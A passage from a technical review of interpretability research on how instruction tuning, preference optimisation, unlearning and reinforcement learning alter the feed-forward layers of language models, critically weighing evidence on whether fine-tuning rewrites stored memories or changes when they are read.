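Wu and colleagues describe the rotation as slight. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) cites the result as suggesting "deep representational changes rather than superficial formatting shifts", but changes of about two percentage points or less in ChatGPT's labels do not support that reading.

Ren and Wang's experiments give some evidence of a deeper change. They asked 15 models to classify words as living or nonliving, and repeated each word with up to 15 other words in between. Repetition made all seven base models more confident in the right answer, whatever the gap. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the gain shrank as the gap grew, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct repetition eventually made the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one. Disabling attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences sharply reduced the effect of repetition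 only in the base models. So tuning seems to change how models process repeated words, but this evidence concerns attention and does not support a rotation in the feed-forward layers.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in angle

Instruction tuning usually changes the weights little. *Shadow-FT* (2025) found that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version differ by less than 2% on average. A difference this small could still involve a large rotation, because a matrix's main directions can be very sensitive to changes in its weights.

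A large turn in a matrix's main direction is weak evidence of a meaningful change unless that direction was clearly stronger than the others to begin with. For example, a matrix with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has main direction (1, 0), but it stretches vectors almost equally in every direction. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 changes the matrix by about 1% of its size, yet turns its main direction by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same replacement would turn the main direction by only 0.6 degrees.

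This matters for feed-forward layers because their variation is spread over many directions. On average, each of Vicuna's first 300 directions accounts for less than 0.08% of the variation. Neighbouring directions must often account for nearly equal shares, so small changes in the weights could rotate them a lot or switch their order.

### Rotations on both sides of a matrix

More recent work measures rotation with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

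W = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The vectors a₁, a₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are b₁, b₂ and so on. These are the singular vectors. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on are positive numbers in decreasing order that give the strength of each term. If W is a feed-forward layer's value matrix and m is its list of memory coefficients, the layer's output is

mW = s₁(m · a₁)b₁ + s₂(m · a₂)b₂ + …

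Each a vector acts like a key that matches a pattern of coefficients, and its b vector is the output for that pattern. Apart from the subtraction of the average value, the b vectors are the principal directions that Wu and colleagues labelled.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares the attention and feed-forward matrices of a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with those of two tuned versions. One was instruction-tuned, and the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on long chains of reasoning.

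In both tuned models, the main singular values changed by nearly the same factor across all layers, except in one of the reasoning model's attention matrices, where the factor was higher. As a control, He and Cao compared the base model with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data, and found no such regularity. If the singular values of a value matrix all grow by the same factor, the layer's output gets stronger but still promotes the same words.

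To study the directions, He and Cao took the dot product of every old a vector with every new one, and did the same for the b vectors, which gave two tables of similarities for each matrix. After they removed the signs, which are arbitrary, the two tables were almost identical. They conclude that tuning rotates both sets of vectors in the same way, and that this shared rotation carries the main semantic content the model learns from tuning.

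However, a shared rotation is different from the rotation in the first section, where a layer's values all turned together. In that case the b vectors would turn and the a vectors would stay where they were, so the two tables would differ. If both sets turn together, the matrix may hardly change at all. When two singular values both equal s, the sum

s(a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ)

stays exactly the same if a₁ and a₂ turn by some angle in their plane and b₁ and b₂ turn by the same angle in theirs. The small matrix above behaves almost like this. Its a and b vectors are identical, and both sets turn by 32 degrees although the matrix changes by only 1%.

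If tuning makes small changes to a matrix with closely spaced singular values, the two tables should therefore be nearly identical. If the value vectors themselves had rotated, the tables would differ, but He and Cao found almost no difference. Their measurements are better evidence that the matrices kept most of their structure than that stored knowledge rotated toward new tasks.

### Angles under supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

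*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) studies rotation during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing correct answers of its own.

Their main task was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. A model dealt 1, 3, 6 and a king could answer (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1). In the generalisation test, jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needs a different answer, such as (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

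Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, give the accuracy under the new rule at three stages of training:

| Model | Best point in supervised tuning | End of supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

During supervised tuning, Llama's accuracy kept improving under the original rule but fell on the variant. Qwen's drop from 19.7% to 17.1% is much less certain, because it amounts to six of the 234 test problems.

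To measure rotation, the later paper uses principal angles, which compare the whole space spanned by the first k singular vectors before and after training. The angles are zero if the space is the same, even if individual vectors have turned within it or switched places. This avoids much of the problem with closely spaced singular values. The paper reports these angles, in degrees:

| Number of leading vectors | After supervised tuning | During reinforcement learning |
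| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 384 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 13.93 | 1.03 |

The leading directions hardly moved in either stage. The jump at 512 may have little to do with what the model learned. If the 512th and 513th singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can swap the order of their singular vectors, which replaces one of the vectors in the subspace used to compute the angles.

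Elsewhere in the same paper, Jin and colleagues report far larger rotations. For an attention matrix in the first layer, the smallest angle is 25 to 30 degrees and the others rise toward 90. The earlier paper gives the same range for the up projection of the first feed-forward layer. In both papers, the curves for supervised tuning and reinforcement learning coincide.

These angles are hard to reconcile with small changes in the weights. According to both papers, the calculation kept all the singular vectors of each matrix. If every angle between the old and new spaces is at least 25 degrees, the matrix must have changed by at least 42% of its size, because the sine of 25 degrees is 0.42. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version differ by less than 2%. The angles below 1 degree are more plausible, but the paper doesn't name the matrix they come from, so they may not describe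 a feed-forward layer.

### Undoing the rotation

Jin and colleagues also tested whether restoring earlier singular vectors brings back the lost ability. In the models from the end of supervised tuning, they replaced the singular vectors with those from the point where accuracy under the new rule had been highest, but kept the final singular values. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers recovered accuracy under the new rule, as did restoring the top 768 vectors and the last 1,024 across all layers. Qwen's accuracy under the new rule hardly changed. Restoring only the singular values made almost no difference in either model.

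Jin and colleagues conclude that rotation of the singular vectors matters far more than changes in the singular values. But the singular values they examined had changed by no more than about 0.005. Restoring every singular vector therefore produces almost the old matrix, which would bring back the old behaviour whatever the training had changed. Restoring only some layers or vectors is more informative, because it shows where the important changes were. However, they restored attention and feed-forward matrices together, so the recovery can't be attributed to the feed-forward layers.

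The earlier paper restored the singular vectors of the original pretrained model instead. According to its abstract, restoring the top 20% of them, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovers 70% to 80% of performance outside the training task. In a reverse test, Jin and colleagues put the singular vectors from the end of supervised tuning into the models trained with reinforcement learning. Llama's accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%. This shows that the difference in weights matters in Llama, but the test has the same weakness as evidence about rotation. The paper is also an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' notes to each other.

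### Limiting the rotation during training

Preventing rotation avoids some of these difficulties. Jin and colleagues tried this in the later paper by removing the part of each training update that acts on the leading singular directions. At the last checkpoint, accuracy under the new rule was 7.7% with this protection and 4.7% without it, a difference of seven problems. Accuracy under the original rule was about 76% either way. The protected model did better under the new rule at nine of the 12 checkpoints, but Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary.

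*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) develops the idea on models that had already gone through instruction tuning. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each protected matrix:

λ‖Aᵀ(W − W₀)B‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, A and B contain its first 768 a and b vectors as columns, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training on math problems, the models took six math tests and six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge and safety. These are the average scores:

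| Model | Tests | Before | Ordinary tuning | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Other | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |

The penalty helped a little in Qwen, preventing about half of the loss on the other tests. It made almost no difference in Llama because ordinary tuning caused no average loss on those tests.

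The penalty is also not specific to rotation, because it applies to any change that links the leading a vectors to the leading b vectors, including a change in singular values alone. And it misses some rotations. Suppose c is a direction at right angles to all 768 protected b vectors, and training adds 0.2s₁a₁cᵀ to the matrix. The output for the pattern a₁ then turns from b₁ toward c by about 11 degrees, but the penalty stays at zero. The paper reports that its method reduces rotation in practice, but the gains in Qwen could come from keeping the weights close to their original values rather than from keeping their directions.

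## Does fine-tuning rewrite the memories or change when they are read?

Measurements of weights and angles show how far tuning moved a matrix, but not whether the movement changed the model's behaviour. To test that, researchers copy one part of the original model into the tuned one, or the reverse, and check which behaviour transfers with it. If restoring the old values brings back an old answer, tuning must have changed those values in a way that affected the answer. If restoring the old memory coefficients brings it back, the values were still usable and tuning had changed how strongly the model activated them.

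### Training a model away from toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, learns to avoid toxic text. They tuned it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of continuations of the same prompt. One continuation, y₊, is the preferred one, and the other, y₋, is toxic. For each pair, training reduces the loss

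−log σ(β log[p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β log[p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)])

Here p is a continuation's probability in the model being trained, p₀ is its probability in the frozen original, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely, and the toxic one less likely, than in the original model.

To find the cells that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final hidden states. They then selected the 128 values whose directions were closest to the classifier's toxic direction. Projecting these values onto the vocabulary gave words such as "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense". Subtracting a multiple of one toxic value from the final hidden state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts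 from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the score to 0.208, yet all the model's weights, including the toxic values, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. The average coefficients of the toxic cells fell because the hidden states had shifted and matched the toxic keys less closely.

The shift came from many tiny changes to values in earlier layers. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that gives many unmatched cells a slightly negative coefficient. Suppose 1,000 such cells each have a coefficient of −0.1, and training moves each of their values by 0.01 against some direction u. Together, these changes move the hidden state by 1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 1 along u. If each value originally has length 1, its cosine similarity with the original is still above 0.9999. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where most values in the layers just before a toxic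 cell had moved against the shift in the hidden state.

Training therefore did change values, but mostly in cells that were inactive on these prompts, and this redirected the toxic ones. Lee and colleagues also confirmed that the suppressed toxicity can return.

### How much the toxic cells explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the values barely move, but dispute how much the toxic cells matter. They took each original model, set the coefficients of chosen cells to their average levels after DPO, and left all the weights alone. These are the resulting toxicity scores, on a different scale from those of Lee and colleagues:

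| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with new coefficients in 256 toxic cells | Original with new coefficients in about half of all cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

DPO makes the 256 cells most closely aligned with toxicity less active, but this accounts for only 24% of its effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma.

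The last column covers every cell whose contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO. Some of these cells have toxic values and became less active, while others have values that point away from toxicity and became more active. Their new coefficients reproduce at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. In GPT-2 and Mistral they exceed it, probably because the selection leaves out all the cells that moved toward toxicity. When Yang and colleagues gave the original models those cells' new coefficients instead, toxicity rose, so the reduction was not just a side effect of changing many cells at once.

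Yang and colleagues sort the helpful cells into four groups by whether a cell's value points toward toxicity and whether its coefficient was positive before training. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the cells, as it would if the signs were random. The groups are therefore a way of adding up many small effects and need not be four separate mechanisms. They also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many values pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

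The swaps are better evidence of redirecting than the similarity of the weights. A value can turn by 8 degrees, moving by about 14% of its length, and still have a cosine of 0.99 with the original. The swaps avoid this problem because they use the original values throughout, and toxicity still falls. They don't show what produced the new coefficients. Small changes to values in earlier layers may have contributed, as Lee and colleagues found.

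Both papers suggest that the changes were small because DPO keeps the tuned model close to the original. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually lacks this constraint, and Lee and colleagues suspect it can therefore make larger, more concentrated changes. The DPO results are therefore weak evidence that all fine-tuning redirects memories rather than rewriting them.

### Swapping coefficients and values after unlearning

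Unlearning methods try to make a model forget chosen material. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two of these methods, DPO and Gradient Difference, remove the material or only stop the model from using it. Gradient Difference trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping its predictions on other text close to what they were before.

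They applied both methods to Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, with ten familiar concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. For each concept, they trained on 6,000 passages from the model's own pretraining data or, for Llama, from a public replica of it. They then restored parts of the original model, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

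The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's word scores over the next 30 tokens. If restoring a part cuts the error from 4 to 1, recovery is 0.75.

Restoring the values gave a recovery score below 0.001 in every layer of both Llama and OLMo. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave a score of 0.8 or more. Restoring attention outputs gave more than 0.3, but this also changed the coefficients in later layers. When Hong and colleagues held those coefficients at their levels in the unlearned model, restoring attention outputs gave only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo. Restoring the coefficients still gave 0.8 or more in a similarly isolated test.

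The near-zero effect of restoring the values doesn't show that tuning left them unchanged. For example, the two-cell layer outputs "Paris" when its coefficients are 1 and 0.2. If tuning changes the coefficients to 0 and 1.2, the output becomes "Rome", and restoring the values has no effect because they never changed. But if tuning had also overwritten the "Paris" value with "Rome", restoring the values would still have no effect, because the first cell's coefficient is now 0.

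Restoring the coefficients brings back "Paris" only if the first value still contains it. The high recovery from coefficients alone is therefore good evidence that the values in the last layers kept most of their content.

The same inference doesn't extend to the middle layers. The restored coefficients come from running the original model on the same text, and near the end of the network its hidden states already contain the answer. If unlearning had overwritten facts about Harry Potter in a middle layer, the original coefficients in the last layers could still produce the right words, because the original model had retrieved those facts before computing those coefficients. Restoring the middle layer's values could also fail to reveal the damage if that layer's coefficients had changed too, or if the overwriting extended over more than five layers.

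Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the values and changes how the model retrieves it. In a separate experiment with four unlearning methods, they found that as answers about the target concept moved away from the originals, answers to unrelated questions did too. They attribute this to a general change in retrieval, but overwriting values that many facts share would have a similar effect, so the result does not help distinguish between the two explanations.

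A model that never learned the material would make a useful comparison. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score for how recoverable the material remains, using three models: one trained on all the data, one trained without the material to be forgotten, and one that has gone through unlearning. The second shows what successful unlearning should look like, since a network can predict some facts from related ones even if it never saw them.

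### Circuits before and after tuning

Other researchers have compared the circuits that produce a behaviour in base and fine-tuned models. Most of this work studies attention heads, which affect the feed-forward layers by changing their inputs.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things mentioned in a text. For example, a model reads that the apple is in box F and the computer is in box Q, then must complete "Box F contains the". With seven boxes, LLaMA-7B gave the right object 66% of the time. Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than entity tracking, reached 82%.

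Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads in LLaMA that were enough for its full accuracy when they replaced every other head's output with its average. They then kept only the same 72 heads in the tuned models:

| Model | Tuned on | Full model | Same 72 heads | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | Not tuned | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
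| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Most of the accuracy that the old circuit reproduces was there before tuning, so the high shares in the last column don't show that it accounts for the improvement. Goat improved by 16 percentage points, and the old circuit's 72 heads reproduce only seven of them. In FLoat they reproduce six. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models directly, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the old ones, such as finding the position of the right object or fetching its name. So tuning seems to have extended an existing mechanism.

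In another test, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the name-fetching heads from the arithmetic models into LLaMA, which raised its accuracy to that of the tuned models. The improvement therefore reaches the answer through those heads, but tuning may not have changed the heads themselves, because better inputs from earlier layers would also improve their outputs.

The feed-forward layers could be one source of better inputs. Prakash and colleagues assumed that all of these layers were involved and left them intact in the 72-head test, so any improvement that tuning had made in them counted toward the performance of the "same" circuit.

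*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) report in *Rewired or Gated?* that the study found the important components stayed the same while the connections between them changed. The same components can therefore be important before and after fine-tuning even when information takes a different route through the network.

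### When the prompt contradicts the memory

Pandere and colleagues applied both comparisons to a task that depends on stored facts. They gave models a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and asked them to complete the same sentence. A model can repeat "basketball" from the prompt or answer from parametric knowledge. The table shows how often each model followed the prompt:

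| Model | Terse claim: base | Terse claim: tuned | Coherent passage: base | Coherent passage: tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to follow a brief false claim. The effect almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the claim came in a coherent passage with invented evidence, such as a description of Messi's career in the NBA. The drop was still 12 points in Qwen.

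Pandere and colleagues attribute the difference to how credible the passage seems. But the passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, so repetition or format could explain part of the difference. The tuned models received the same plain text as the base models, without the chat formatting that marks a user's turn, so they may respond differently to a false claim in an ordinary conversation.

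To compare the circuits, Pandere and colleagues ranked attention heads by how strongly they affected the choice between the two answers. They measured the overlap between the top heads in the base and tuned models as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one list. Two lists of ten with nine heads in common have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across the three families, far above chance. The connections overlapped less, at 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen, though these numbers depend on how many connections one counts. For Qwen, the overlap was 0.67 among the top ten and 0.35 among the top thousand.

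They also tested whether the heads cause the behaviour. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer lowered the rate of following the terse claim by 31 points in base Llama, 41 in base Qwen and 83 in base Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network hardly changed it. The effects were smaller in the tuned models, by 10 to 34 points, partly because those models seldom followed the claim even without suppression.

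Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning "gates" the circuit, changing the influence of existing heads without replacing them. They examined only attention heads, so this is indirect evidence about feed-forward memories. The tuned model's behaviour may be better evidence that those memories survived. When tuned Gemma rejected the false claim, it usually gave the stored answer. It gave neither answer on only 48 of 870 prompts. If tuning had overwritten these facts, the model could not have produced them so often.

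That argument covers only a narrow set of facts. The test used only prompts with single-token answers, and 70% of the prompts for Llama and Qwen were about which sport an athlete plays. It can't detect damage to rarer facts or to facts with longer answers.

### Rewards that don't contain the answers

Reinforcement learning on math problems normally rewards correct answers, but Qwen2.5-Math also improved on some math tests when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues investigated whether this training makes the model retrieve test answers it memorised in pretraining (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026).

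Random rewards contain no information about which answer is right. If a model starts giving the correct answers after such training, it must already have been able to produce them, whether from memory or by reasoning. Several findings point to memory. Yan and colleagues found that the base Qwen model, given only part of a question from the public math test MATH-500, could often complete the question and answer it, while Llama-3.1-8B could not. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the answers fell, while its perplexity on questions and answers together rose. On LiveMathBench, a newer test they use as a control, answer perplexity remained high.

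To locate the change, Yan and colleagues replaced the feed-forward weights in some of the tuned model's layers with the base weights. They tested this on questions that they classed as leaked from two benchmarks:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 78% | 50% |
| Tuned | 98% | 88% |
| Tuned, with base weights in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Tuned, with base weights in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |

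When Yan and colleagues reset layers 18 to 20, the model lost 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. But when they kept only layers 18 to 22 tuned and reset the rest, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, slightly below the base model's. These layers contribute to the improvement but can't produce it alone.

The base model's scores are also surprisingly high. Yan and colleagues define leaked questions as those that the base model got wrong and the tuned model got right, yet the base model scores 78% on the MATH-500 set. Its answers may vary between attempts, so some questions may have gone from wrong to right without any change in the model.

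The resets replace all three feed-forward matrices together, so they can't be used to separate the effect of new keys from that of new values. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the matrices by replacing the gate or up projection with its average, or the down projection with random numbers, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Disabling the gate or up projection had the largest effect around layers 21 and 22, which they interpret as a sign that training concentrated its changes there. However, this test measures how much the model depends on a matrix, not how much training changed it. Disabling a matrix that was just as important in the base model would also have a large effect.

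They also write that these layers "permanently rotate the feature space", but they infer the rotation without measuring an angle, as Wu and colleagues do in their account of instruction tuning.

A comparison of two attempts at the same question gives more direct evidence of redirecting. The tuned model correctly answered "4" in one attempt but answered "3" in the other. According to vocabulary projection, feed-forward layers 23 to 25 promoted "4" both times, but a signal at layer 19 was weaker in the failed attempt. Yan and colleagues therefore describe the feed-forward layers as a fixed store whose contents may or may not reach the output. Elsewhere they describe training as encoding memorised features in the same network, which would be closer to overwriting. One question isn't enough to tell which description is right.

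In a final experiment, Yan and colleagues scaled the coefficients of ten cells in layer 18 and left the values unchanged. Lowering the coefficients reduced accuracy on leaked questions by 3.8%, and raising them increased it by 4.4%. They call these coefficients "keys", although they changed no key weights. They chose the cells partly by whether their values promote the correct answer, so amplifying them could help even if the model had never memorised the question. Scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which makes that explanation less likely. But scaling the ten cells changed accuracy by only about 4%, which suggests that most of the memorised answers depend on many other cells.

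### Tracing math and code models

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, used causal tracing to compare Llama-2-7B with two models built on it, MetaMath-7B for mathematics and CodeLlama-7B for programming. They added noise to random input tokens instead of a subject's name, and measured how much restoring each hidden state raised the probability of the tokens in the correct solution. The effects were largest in the lower layers of the base model, while higher layers accounted for a larger share in the tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning moves task knowledge to higher layers.

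However, they divided each layer's effect by the total for all layers, so a drop in the lower layers alone can look like a shift to the upper ones. Suppose restoring the lower layers has an effect of 6 and restoring the upper layers has an effect of 2. The upper layers' share is 25%. If tuning reduces the lower effect to 3 and leaves the upper one unchanged, the upper layers' share rises to 40%.

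A real shift could come from either redirecting or overwriting. Tracing restores whole hidden states, which combine the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, so it can't isolate any cell's value. Fine-tuning could have stored new content in the upper layers, or the tuned models could be using old content later in the network. Hase and colleagues found that a large tracing effect also doesn't show where an individual fact is easiest to edit.

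Zhang and colleagues supported their conclusion with a second experiment, in which they used LoRA to tune one layer of Llama 2 at a time on math problems. Tuning a higher layer improved math scores more and did less harm to general knowledge than tuning a lower one, although the differences were only about one or two percentage points. This helps in choosing which layer to train, but a good layer for learning a task isn't necessarily where the base model stored what it already knew about that task.

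*Behemoth* (2026) found such a mismatch in models trained on artificial facts. Activation patching, the general technique behind causal tracing, identified the blocks where ROME edits worked best. Fine-tuning worked better on the final blocks, which learned the edits equally well and preserved more of the other facts.

### Redirecting against overwriting

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning redirects memories comes from experiments that changed coefficients and left the values alone. Yang and colleagues reproduced most of the effect of preference training with new coefficients. Hong and colleagues undid most of the effect of unlearning by restoring the old coefficients. When they also restored attention outputs, recovery exceeded 0.9, so changed values in the last layers can explain little of the difference.

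But these are also the cases where redirecting should be easiest. Fine-tuning can make a model avoid an insult, withhold a fact about Harry Potter or retrieve a memorised answer by changing how the model uses what it already contains. Training on facts new to the model is different, because the answer may not be in any existing value. ROME shows that changing a feed-forward layer's values can add new content, and ordinary gradient descent can change the same weights.

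A more direct test would copy all the tuned values, and only those, into the original model. If the new behaviour did not appear, the values alone could not be responsible for it. Even if it did, that would not prove overwriting, because in GPT-2 small changes to the values of many inactive cells were enough to redirect the toxic ones. Researchers would also have to check whether the old content was gone, for example by applying the coefficients that used to produce the old answer to the tuned values, in both the middle and last layers.

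## Is it better to train the keys or the values?

If fine-tuning works mainly by changing when a model reads its memories, developers should be able to freeze the values, train only the keys and lose very little performance. Training only the values should work less well. Qiu and colleagues tested this, first by editing facts and then by tuning Llama 2 with LoRA. Training the keys worked better in most of their tests, but the evidence is weaker than the scores suggest.

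### The direct comparison

For the edits, they trained either the keys or the values of selected layers to give a new answer. ROME calculates its new values by solving a linear problem, which doesn't work for keys because a non-linear function comes after them. Qiu and colleagues therefore used ordinary gradient-based training for both. On CounterFact, the new answer beat the old one in 100% of cases with either matrix. The differences appeared in rephrased prompts and in similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same (a measure called specificity):

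| Edit | Rephrased prompts: values | Rephrased prompts: keys | Specificity: values | Specificity: keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, one fact | 98.18 | 98.44 | 6.04 | 28.89 |
| GPT-2 XL, one fact | 71.02 | 83.78 | 68.33 | 66.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten facts | 45.50 | 57.14 | 66.74 | 73.48 |

On GPT-J, training the keys gives much higher specificity than training the values, but both scores are very low. The values' score of 6.04 can't be an unavoidable result of editing values, because MEMIT also changes only values, and 10,000 of its edits lowered GPT-J's specificity by only about ten points. More likely, gradient training moved the values much further than necessary. In GPT-2 XL, training the values gave slightly better specificity for single edits, although training the keys did better on rephrased prompts.

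For the second comparison, Qiu and colleagues applied LoRA to one matrix at a time in Llama-2-7B. They tuned the model on Alpaca and tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Separately, they tuned it on a mixture of six tasks, with at most 5,000 examples from each, and tested it on the same six:

| Matrix trained | MMLU, rank 8 | Six-task average, rank 8 | Six-task average, rank 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
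| Values (down projection) | 46.28 | 63.01 | 59.81 |
| Keys (gate projection) | 46.79 | 68.13 | 67.04 |
| Keys (up projection) | 46.99 | 68.29 | 68.18 |
| Attention queries and values | 46.77 | 59.59 | 62.90 |

The three feed-forward matrices have the same number of trainable parameters here, so size doesn't explain the difference. Their MMLU scores are nearly the same. On the six tasks, training the keys scores about five points higher on average than training the values at rank 8, but most of that gap comes from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Training the values scored 53.5 on QNLI, barely better than guessing, while training either set of keys scored about 78. Without QNLI, the averages are 64.9 for the values and 66.2 to 66.3 for the keys.

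Training the values also gave better results on some tasks. At rank 8, it scored 67.4 on sorting news posts into 20 categories, against 55.3 and 56.8 for training the keys. But at rank 16 it scored only 54.4 on this task, and its average over all six tasks fell too. A higher rank gives LoRA more freedom, so the 13-point drop probably reflects unstable training. Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference is due to chance.

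Training the keys gave a higher six-task average than training the values at both ranks, with or without LoRA on attention as well, and when the researchers stored the base model's weights in 4 bits, though the size of the advantage varied. These comparisons all use the same tasks and base model, so they are not independent replications. The study is a very short paper from a conference track for "tiny papers", and Qiu and colleagues caution that some of the differences may not be significant.

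### Better targets or easier training?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing how a model controls its knowledge may be more effective than changing the knowledge itself. They also suggest that keys may simply be easier to optimise, because a key only has to match the hidden state more or less strongly, while a value has to move accurately toward the intended output. In that case, training the keys could work better even if the values are an equally good place for the change.

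The timings partly support this. On zsRE, another set of facts, making a single edit to GPT-J took 83 seconds by training the values and 13 seconds by training the keys. But on CounterFact, both methods took about 0.8 seconds.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could also produce a difference. The two-cell layer from the first section scores "Paris" 1.6 points above "Rome". Suppose one step moves every trained number by 0.1 in the direction that favours "Rome". This is roughly how training starts with Adam, the optimiser that Qiu and colleagues used for the edits. The step leaves these gaps between "Paris" and "Rome":

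| Version of the layer | Before training | Values trained | Keys trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Keys doubled, values halved | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

Both versions of the layer give the same output for every input before training. But the keys learn twice as fast as the values in the original version, and the reverse is true in the rescaled version. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore reflect the sizes of the weights rather than what they store. LoRA has the same problem because its correction doesn't scale with the size of the weights it corrects.

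The remedy is to try several learning rates for each matrix and compare the best results. Qiu and colleagues instead took their LoRA settings unchanged from an existing code repository. They found that training the keys worked better under those settings. This is useful to anyone using the same settings, but it is weak evidence about where knowledge is easiest to change.

### Later tests give different winners

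In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. They applied rank-1 LoRA to one feed-forward matrix at a time to find the best balance between safe responses and accuracy in math, science and coding. Training the up projection alone often matched training all three matrices and did better on two coding tests. Training only the gate or only the down projection gave a worse balance.

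This result only half supports the idea that training keys is better than training values. If the gate and the up projection both count as keys, training one set of keys (the up projection) did best, but training the other (the gate) did no better than training all the matrices. *MemoryLLM* counts only the up projection as keys, and under that naming the same result would clearly favor keys. But *STEM* found signs that the gate contributes more to a layer's response to context. If tuning mainly changes which texts activate a cell, training the gate should work well.

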